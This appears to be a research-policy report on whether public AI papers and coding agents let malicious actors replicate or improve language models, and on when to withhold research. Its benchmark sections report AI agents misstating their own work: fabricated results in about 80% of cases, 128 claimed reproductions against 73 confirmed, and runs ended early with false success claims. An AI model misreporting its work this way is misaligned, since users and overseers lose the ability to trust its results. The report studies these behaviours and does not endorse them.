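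DeepSeek tried its form of attention and its mixture of experts in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, before using them in a larger training run. The V3 report shows that both methods still work in a model with 671 billion parameters, which the papers that introduced them could not have shown. For someone trying to improve a model, a report on a finished model can be more useful than several papers on single ideas, because another developer has already paid for the experiments that show which ideas to keep.

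### What it costs to develop an idea

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the ideas in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From reports on these models and their predecessors, he listed 36 pre-training innovations the developers had used. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave it. The experiments in the original transformer paper totaled 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Those in a 2024 paper on training a model to predict several tokens at once totaled 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, almost ten thousand times as much.

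Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2. At the speed and price assumed in the previous section, eight H100s would finish 10²¹ FLOP in under four days for about $1,400. Nine of the 18 took negligible compute, in most cases because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and don't need a full training run to check. Barnett also found that a hardware limit equivalent to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

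The result for hardware is weaker than that for total compute. Barnett's table gives the speed of the chips for only 23 innovations, and the 13 without a figure include most of the largest experiments. A negligible amount of computation can also require a big machine. For example, the developers of one method for dividing a model among chips used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

All 18 innovations in the table that took little compute appeared in 2023 or earlier, and most serious builders have had them for years. The eight from 2024 each took at least 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, Barnett finds that the compute behind an innovation grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers may have used more compute because they had more, and Barnett expects that people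 under a compute cap would use less.

His totals cover only published experiments, so they leave out abandoned ideas and most of the later work that showed a method still worked in bigger models. The experiments behind DeepSeek's own five innovations total about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the compute used for the final V3 run, excluding anything DeepSeek tried and dropped.

Developers who read about an innovation don't have to pay to discover it. For example, in the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, DeepMind trained many models to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. Barnett estimates that the experiments used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, worth roughly $150,000 in chip time at $2 per chip-hour. The study found that as compute grows, parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion. Anyone can apply this finding by changing two numbers before a training run.

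### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The results of a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain, the improvements they measured or took from other studies had a combined effect of less than a factor of 100 in small models.

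They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see how the gap between them changed. In both designs, the loss approaches a floor of about 1.9 along a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵃ

where C is compute and A and a are constants for each design. The exponent a was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain from switching to a transformer grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments it was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level, which an LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach.

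If the curves are extended to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a notable 2023 model, they imply a 352-fold gain from the move to transformers as developers first scaled them. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all the other changes together multiply it by another 2.6 after an adjustment for overlap. The total gain is roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it.

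These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older chips. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The multipliers are rough, but the two large changes account for most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried. If they are right, builders with the most compute have gained far more from published algorithms than small ones have. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips.

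*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible reason for it. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work better with more compute. Researchers who knew they would continue to have little compute might look for different methods and perhaps find them.

Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, cited by Scher, describe ideas that do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small experiments can also make a useful idea look like a failure. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have brought little benefit, and a laboratory that tried it might have given up on the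 idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Sanderson's group, reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

That result is compatible with Barnett's table, which lists the transformer among the innovations that needed the fewest resources. Barnett counted what it took to produce the first paper, and the transformer's full value became clear only when others trained much larger ones. Someone with eight chips can get a promising result but can't tell which of fifty promising results will hold up in a run that costs millions of dollars. An improver with little money has to wait for a richer laboratory to find out and publish.

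An actor with a large cluster can get more from public algorithms just by training bigger models with them. This may be one reason Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute.

### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress also matters to someone who isn't trying to surpass the best models. If training methods keep improving, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, and more people can afford it. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

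Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. With corrected data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. They assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times lower than the estimate.

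Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and compares the compute used for models at similar levels. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across model families. Other analyses of the data give factors of 10 or 20. With so few models to compare, a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 5¹²-fold improvement over a year.

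MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, estimating that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. These figures include gains from post-training and are based only on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

The lowest figure comes from a controlled experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one public training method and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models by a factor of 3.7. Both together improved it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small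 to show many of the gains and left out post-training.

The table applies these rates to a capability that now costs $700 million to train, the previous section's estimate for Grok 4. It assumes that chip prices and the rates stay constant.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost is $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models, pre-training | 1.57× | $284 million | 11 years |
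| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3× | $78 million | 4.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mostly pre-training | 6× | $19 million | 2.8 years |
| MIRI, low end, with post-training | 16× | $2.7 million | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, high end, with post-training | 60× | $190,000 | 1.2 years |

Better chips would speed this up somewhat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

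A malicious actor reading public papers would not get the full benefit of the higher rates. Some of the efficient models behind those rates were probably trained on the outputs of larger models, and the estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger ones. Developers also train models on the kinds of questions that appear in benchmarks, so a model can catch up in test scores while still being less useful in practice. Companies also keep some of their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says this secrecy could considerably slow the spread of progress to smaller developers, but expects them to catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its advances.

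In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, says his best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. For an actor who has only the public literature, a figure towards the lower end of that range seems more likely. Even a factor of 3 a year would make a $700 million run affordable for many more organisations in five years. By then, however, they could almost certainly download an equally good model, unless open-weight releases had stopped.

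### Starting from an open-weight model

Someone trying to improve a model can start with an open-weight model that has already been pre-trained and apply published post-training methods, which take far less compute than pre-training. Post-training DeepSeek-V3 took 5,000 of its 2.788 million training chip-hours, less than 0.2%, or $10,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of producing the training examples, some of which came from another DeepSeek model that was better at reasoning.

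Besides further training or distillation, a developer can improve a model without changing its weights, by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho also cites a survey in which single post-training innovations usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Another estimate he cites puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about 10 times more compute on science and mathematics tests. Those models also cost more to run, because they write much more before answering. DeepSeek's R1 shows how much post-training can improve a model, since DeepSeek made it from the same base model as V3.

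An outsider today would gain less than these multipliers suggest, because they compare models with and without a method, and the companies that release open-weight models have usually applied the main methods already. A second team that repeats the same kind of training on similar problems should expect a much smaller gain. Compute may also become more of an obstacle. Barnett notes that developers are spending more and more on reinforcement learning, so post-training experiments may not stay inexpensive.

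A model has more room for improvement in a narrow field that its original developer paid little attention to or deliberately left out. This is the most plausible kind of improvement for a small malicious group to attempt, because it needs neither a new architecture nor a large cluster. Withholding new pre-training papers would not prevent it, and the basic post-training methods have been public for years.

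The group would still need good examples from the field and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In programming and mathematics, software can check thousands of answers an hour. In fields where only an expert or a laboratory experiment can check an answer, each check takes time and money, and a paper on reinforcement learning doesn't reduce either.

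## AI agents that turn papers into working systems

A published method is little use to someone who can't program it, test it and work out why it fails. Most readers of AI papers lack that skill, and most malicious readers presumably do too. AI agents may now be able to do part of this work for them.

Agents widen Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of readers who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Previously, an organisation with money for chips but no machine-learning staff could do nothing with a paper on a new training method. Now it could give the paper to an agent. Withholding a paper is also most likely to matter for this kind of actor. Agents don't supply the chips, so they help much less when an individual wants to train a large model.

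Several research groups have measured how much of the skill agents can replace by giving them real papers and checking what they produce.

### From the paper to a checked result

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Reproducing one paper can take hundreds of these rounds.

The agent first reads the paper for the method, the data, the settings and the results to reproduce. Where the paper omits a setting, the agent has to guess it or find it in related work, as Leahy did with GPT-2. The agent then installs the software, resolves conflicts between versions and downloads the data. Next it writes the code, tries it on a small scale, fixes the errors and starts the full experiment. If the result differs from the published one, the cause could be a misread sentence, a mistake in the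 data processing or a bad setting, and testing each explanation may take hours.

A long project also produces more code, notes and logs than a model can process at once. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system built to handle this. A coordinating agent assigns reading, planning, programming and experiments to specialised agents, and they all record in shared files what they tried and what went wrong. When the team removed the shared files, the system's score on a replication test fell by 6.41 points out of 100.

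Agents have been especially unreliable at reporting their own results. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, found that a coding agent from early 2025 produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, often after its code had failed to run. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) therefore proposes a workflow in which an agent may mark a result as matched only after its saved files pass a set of checks, and the agent's final message does not count as evidence.

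### PaperBench

The usual starting point for measuring this ability is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI published in April 2025. Agents had to replicate 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for special presentation in 2024. They had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. The researchers then ran each submission on a fresh machine to separate real results from numbers that an agent had just written into a file.

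One of each paper's authors helped to write its marking scheme, or rubric. A rubric divides the replication into parts and the parts into smaller ones, ending in requirements that a submission either meets or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the output matches the paper. The score for each part is the weighted average of the scores below it:

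score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of a smaller part and wᵢ is its importance. An agent can therefore earn points for sensible code that never produces the right result, and a score of 20% does not mean that it replicated a fifth of the papers.

An expert needed tens of hours to mark one submission, so the team used a language model, o3-mini, as the judge. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human experts' verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement).

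The best agent in the main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored less than 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the team removed the option to stop, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The humans could also use AI assistants, so their scores don't measure what people can do unaided.

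Chen and colleagues appear to have reported the highest scores published since then for the full test. The table shows them alongside the three highest scores in the original paper.

| Agent | Average score | Time limit | Chip | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple agent (2025) | 21.0% | 12 hours | A10 | o3-mini |
| o1, unable to stop early (2025) | 24.4% | 12 hours | A10 | o3-mini |
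| o1, unable to stop early, longer run (2025) | 26.0% | 36 hours | A10 | o3-mini |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex (2026) | 29.5% | 24 hours | H20 | GPT-5.4 |
| GLM-5 in AiScientist (2026) | 33.7% | 24 hours | H20 | GPT-5.4 |

The papers and rubrics are the same, but the time limits, chips and judges differ, so the scores can't show exactly how much agents have improved. GLM-5 scored 22.6% in the simple kind of agent from 2025, so most of its lead over the older results comes from the way AiScientist organises the work. If the newer judge is stricter, the models themselves may have improved more than the scores suggest.

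The cost has fallen more clearly. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt with o1 cost $400 in model fees, whereas AiScientist with GLM-5 averaged about $12 per paper. GLM-5 is also open-weight, so its developer can't stop anyone from using it this way.

Scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, a simplified version of the test, are much higher than scores on the full version and easy to confuse with them. For example, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, far above its result on the full test. The Code-Dev judge reads the code but nobody runs it, so the scores measure whether an agent can write plausible code for a paper, not whether the code works. Some recent work, including *ReproAgent* (2026), uses Code-Dev.

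PaperBench also gives agents clarifications that an ordinary reader would lack, which the original authors supplied wherever their papers were vague. Missing details were a large part of why GPT-2 was hard to copy, so the scores probably overstate what an agent could do with the paper alone.

### RECLAIM: papers with and without code

A newer test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), gave agents only what researchers had made public for each of 100 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading conference. It sorted the papers into three tiers according to what was missing from the public material.

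| Tier | What the authors released | Work left for the agent | Best agent's success rate | Share of NeurIPS sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% (14 of 34) | 33% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% (9 of 33) | 44% |
| Reimplement | No code; the data are public | Write the method from the paper, then run it | 15% (5 of 33) | 13% |

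The last column comes from 687 papers that the team's software classified before the final selection. The remaining 10% had no experiments to reproduce or depended on material that outsiders couldn't get.

Before any agent started, the team set one target for each paper: the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's main claim. For example, one paper describes a way of adapting an image model without the usual training calculations, and the agent had to reach the paper's accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. The agent received the paper, any supplement, links to the released material, the target and a limit on chip time, which was at most 96 hours on one H100.

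A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from the logs and output files. It traced each reported number back to the run that produced it and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. People also graded all 396 attempts that got started, without seeing the model's grades. Their grades agreed with the model's about as well as PaperBench's judge agreed with its experts (F1 of 0.82).

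Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each paper. Three used open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7) and the fourth used Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Together, they succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on the first two tiers. On the third, Muse Spark did best, reproducing 15% of the papers to DeepSeek's 12%. Weighted by how common each tier is at the conference, DeepSeek's results correspond to reproducing about 30% of the papers that would qualify.

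All four agents did worst when there was no code. DeepSeek fell from 41% in the first tier to 27% in the second and 12% without code. The drop from 41% to 12% is unlikely to be due to which papers were in each tier, but the drop from 41% to 27% could be. For the other agents, the first two tiers differed by less than nine percentage points. Missing code therefore seems to hurt agents much more than missing weights, at least when the model is small enough to retrain within the budget.

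Code shows many details that a paper may leave vague, such as how the authors cleaned the data and calculated the score. Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 ran the authors' own main program. More than half of the failed attempts also ran it, so working code was far from enough. Some agents tested the wrong model file. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper, and an agent had to notice this and decide which to follow.

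The tiers contain different papers, which limits what comparing them can show. Papers whose code is private may also have more complicated methods, or results that nobody could reproduce. The models may have seen some of the released code during training, which would raise the success rates in the first two tiers. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people attempt the same papers, but they cite a 2019 study by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. Those papers were older and the work had no fixed budget, so the gap between 64% and the agents' 15% is only a rough guide to how far agents trail a skilled and patient person.

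### Stopping early and claiming success

Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their chip budgets, so they usually did not fail for lack of compute. Agents gave up, or reported a result and ended the run, with most of the budget left. This was clearest on the papers with the largest budgets, where agents used 6.2% of the time they had and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

The most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 attempts, 38 of them in the tier without code. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they usually tested the component against a published figure before starting the expensive run. An experienced engineer would do the same, and could tell an agent to do it. The two stronger agents made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones, so better models may soon need fewer reminders.

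The agents' own reports were unreliable. The agents claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the auditing model confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. A skilled user could check an agent's claims by reading the logs, but an unskilled user would have to trust them and would often build on a method that doesn't work.

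A determined user could also try many times. The average attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, including chips. If every attempt at a paper without code had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would cost about $120 and have an 80% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The true chance is probably lower, because the 15% is an average over papers and an agent that misreads a difficult paper once is likely to misread it again. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked. Comparing each attempt's result with the published one can help, provided the agent got its number from a real experiment.

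All of these figures come from fairly weak agents, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models due to their cost. The rates they report are best taken as a lower bound on what someone with access to the leading commercial models could achieve. With only one attempt per paper, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

### How much description an agent needs

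RECLAIM compares different papers, whereas *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) keeps the task the same and varies the description. It is based on a public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Each record comes with its code, so the researchers could give an agent the code for one record and ask it to reach the next.

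They scored each attempt by the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it recovered half of the improvement. Some agents got no description of the change, while others got pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program), a plain-language explanation, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these.

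Without a description, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 40 to 43% with pseudocode, 16 to 26% with the explanation, and 12 to 25% with the imitation paper, depending on how the agent organised its search. With all three, it recovered at most 46%. At least for this model, pseudocode, the form closest to code, was about twice as useful as prose, which fits RECLAIM's result.

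The other models followed this pattern less closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the imitation paper. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single description than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and broke the program, but with all three descriptions it recovered up to 41%. The descriptions were also more exact than most papers, since the team had derived them from the actual code changes and checked them.

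Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini make several improvements in sequence, each building on its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second from the correct human-written program instead, it recovered about 60%, so most of the decline came from flaws in its earlier work. Copying a modern language model involves dozens of changes that depend on one another, and an agent that gets each of them partly right could recover very little of their combined benefit.

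Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones do far better in the same contest. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the chip-rental company Prime Intellect, describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a variant of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930. This took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $28,000, or less than $3 a run.

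### Going beyond the paper

A malicious actor who wants to improve a model, rather than just copy it, needs agents that can find improvements nobody has described to them. In a later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents had no internet access and started with only a training program that needed 3,290 steps, compared with the human record of 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps to 2,726 after almost nine days on eight chips, closing 82% of the gap. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, closed 52%.

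None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect reports that the ideas behind the gains all resembled ones in the literature, and that nearly every model proposed them. The better models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier setup. The company has a commercial interest in research that uses a lot of chips, but it published the logs.

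These agents couldn't look anything up, so their knowledge of the literature must have come from their training. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own machines can get many published ideas about training models from its weights, even if the original papers are removed from the web.

The contest suits agents because the goal is a single number and each trial is short. Builders of language models have such a number, the training loss, but much of their research involves deciding what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that kind of work. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about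 detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, extra money for chips, and access to the web. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper. The only fault in its tools that it couldn't fix was a bug in the agent software, which the researchers patched. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had made a prediction about this expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

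The original researchers then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agent had started with ideas much like the researchers' own but dropped them after tests that were too small to be conclusive. In one project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. It also asked for comments from AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agent responded by adding caveats to its claims instead of changing the research, and it finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

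Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew an AI had written the papers. But Kirgis and colleagues got similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. They also found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data, a marked improvement on the fabricated results of 2025.

Agents can help improve AI models without being good researchers themselves. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, an account of a contest in training small models, reports that coding agents made it much easier for contestants to try speculative ideas. An actor with one competent researcher and several agents could test far more published methods than the researcher could alone, but would rely on the researcher to choose among them.

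### Larger runs, novices and stronger models

All of these experiments are tiny compared with training a capable language model. The largest budget in RECLAIM was 96 chip-hours, while GPT-3 would take about 219,000 on the same chips. The replication programs that agents wrote for PaperBench ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. No agent in these tests had to keep a thousand chips working together for weeks or decide whether a jump in the loss would pass. Most of the tacit knowledge that Meta acquired with OPT-175B was about such problems, and a wrong decision on a thousand rented chips wastes $2,000 or more an hour. Even an agent that failed far less often than those in RECLAIM could be too unreliable to manage such a run unsupervised.

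The people running the tests were also experts. They chose suitable papers, confirmed that the links worked, set the budgets and prepared the machines. A novice would have to do all of that, starting with deciding which of thousands of papers to use. None of these studies tested the skill barrier directly by comparing novices who have an agent with novices who don't. Their results suggest that agents currently help a competent engineer more than a beginner, because the engineer can tell when an agent has stopped too soon or reported a false success.

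None of the tests involved a harmful goal either. A company that runs its own model can make it refuse harmful requests or close suspicious accounts, but many steps in reproducing a paper look the same whatever the purpose. No company monitors open-weight agents, and the strongest agent in RECLAIM was open-weight.

The strongest models may be ones that outsiders can't test. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Yet according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in that family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Laboratories may use better agents internally, but a malicious outsider would have to steal them to use them.

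## Withholding research: the argument and the practice

AI agents have increased the number of people who could use a paper on AI methods. In most cases, a paper's authors and their employers still decide whether to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe, who described the "Goldilocks zone", also proposed a way for authors to judge whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. They wrote a year after OpenAI held back GPT-2, while AI researchers were arguing about whether to publish everything they found.

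### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only whether a publication would cause more misuse than it prevents. They leave out its value to science, the economy and public oversight, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing. They focus on deliberate misuse, though they think similar reasoning applies to careless users.

Publication makes little difference if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves, learning it from one another, or reading it in a paper that another research group is about to publish. Authors often give this last possibility as a reason to go ahead. Shevlane and Dafoe tell authors to disregard it and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, attackers get knowledge that the groups together could have kept from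 them. This is a good argument for a shared norm. Without one, an author who withholds a paper delays attackers at most until a rival publishes.

Attackers must also be able to understand and apply the knowledge. Some will never see the paper or not understand it, and others will lack the equipment, data or skills needed to use it. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a description of a system that detects fake text shows a forger what to avoid.

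A paper can help defenders by alerting them to a threat or giving them an idea for a defence, if either is new to them. It may also lead more people to look for defences. But an effective defence may not exist, and if one does, it has to reach everyone who needs it. That is easy when one company can change a website's code, but hard when millions of people have to replace equipment or change their habits.

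### Why software flaws are different

When security researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately, wait, and then publish. By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, disclosure of this kind often favours defence. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, because finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

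AI researchers borrowed heavily from this practice when they argued about GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Grover's developers, whose code for generating fake news the students had adapted, argued that malicious actors could easily build such a model and that defenders needed one to study.

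Shevlane and Dafoe deny that conclusions about software carry over to AI, and they compare other fields to show how much the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders can vary. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He knew of no complete remedy except to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

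They argue that misuse of AI is often hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. A program might detect the fake, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes raise false alarms. Forgers can also adapt to a detector. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the detector did worse on the rest until the team trained it on many more articles like those.

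Defenders may also learn less from publication than attackers do. The defender is often a large technology company such as Facebook, whose own researchers might well have made the same discovery. Few attackers could have made it themselves, but many might be able to follow a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

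They base this conclusion on reasoning and a handful of examples, mostly of fake text and fake voices, and it fits other uses of AI less well. If someone uses a model to find flaws in software, defenders can again patch them, and the same factors might favour publication. Their method of asking separate questions about attackers and defenders is more durable than their overall verdict on AI.

### Two invented papers

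Suppose one research group has found a way to adapt an open-weight speech model so that a caller can imitate a particular person live and pass the voice checks some banks use. A second group has found a better way to route tokens in mixture-of-experts models, which reduces the compute needed to train them by a third. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to both findings.

| Factor | Voice imitation | More efficient training |
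|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Probably not soon, since few fraudsters do research | A well-equipped state might find it or something similar, but a small group would not |
| Could they apply it? | Yes, with the code and one graphics card | Only with a large cluster, or by waiting for someone to release a model trained this way |
| Does publication help the search for defences? | Yes, it shows banks a specific weakness | Hardly, because there is no specific attack to study |
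| Is there an effective defence? | Banks can use other identity checks, but relatives who get a call can do less | That depends on what someone later does with the model |
| What does it cost to spread? | A moderate amount for banks and a lot for the public | Nobody can say without knowing the attack |

So the group with the voice method can reasonably warn the banks, give them time to change their checks, and then publish how often the checks failed but not the code. Few honest people would lose anything, since film dubbers and patients who have lost their voices do not need to deceive a bank.

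The efficiency method is much harder to judge because its harm is indirect. For it to cause harm, an open-weight developer would have to adopt the method, use the saving to train a better model, and release it. Someone else would then have to remove the safeguards and use the model for something earlier models couldn't do. The researchers control none of these steps but would have to estimate the chance of each. The benefits are much easier to see. A laboratory that spends $100 million on a training run would save about $33 million, and nearly everyone who used the method would be a company, university or hobbyist with a legitimate purpose.

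Withholding this one paper would also have little benefit. Reducing compute by a third is a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, that gain equals log 1.5 / log 3, or about 0.37 years of progress. Even perfect secrecy would therefore delay everyone by at most a little over four months, or about two months if the compute needed fell tenfold every year.

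However, ten independent gains of this size would multiply to a factor of about 58, or somewhat less because gains tend to shrink when combined. The literature as a whole can therefore matter a great deal even if no single paper seems worth withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider the whole field is meant for such cases. For efficiency research, though, a rule for the whole field would mean hiding much of machine learning from many honest readers to hinder a few malicious ones. The debate, including Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, does not settle whether that would be worthwhile.

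### Omitting, delaying and sharing selectively

Authors worried about a paper have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, suggests that they decide separately what to release, when, to whom and on what terms.

A team can release its main finding but withhold the data, the trained model or parts of the code. The Partnership on AI notes that code for training on one chip is much less open to misuse than code that runs easily on hundreds. Omitting code seems to hinder copying, since the agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested did worst on papers without it. Better agents will probably reduce this effect, and the omission hinders honest readers just as much. Authors can misjudge which parts are safe to release. The Partnership on AI gives the hypothetical example of a student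 who reconstructs a dangerous system from the parts that its makers thought harmless.

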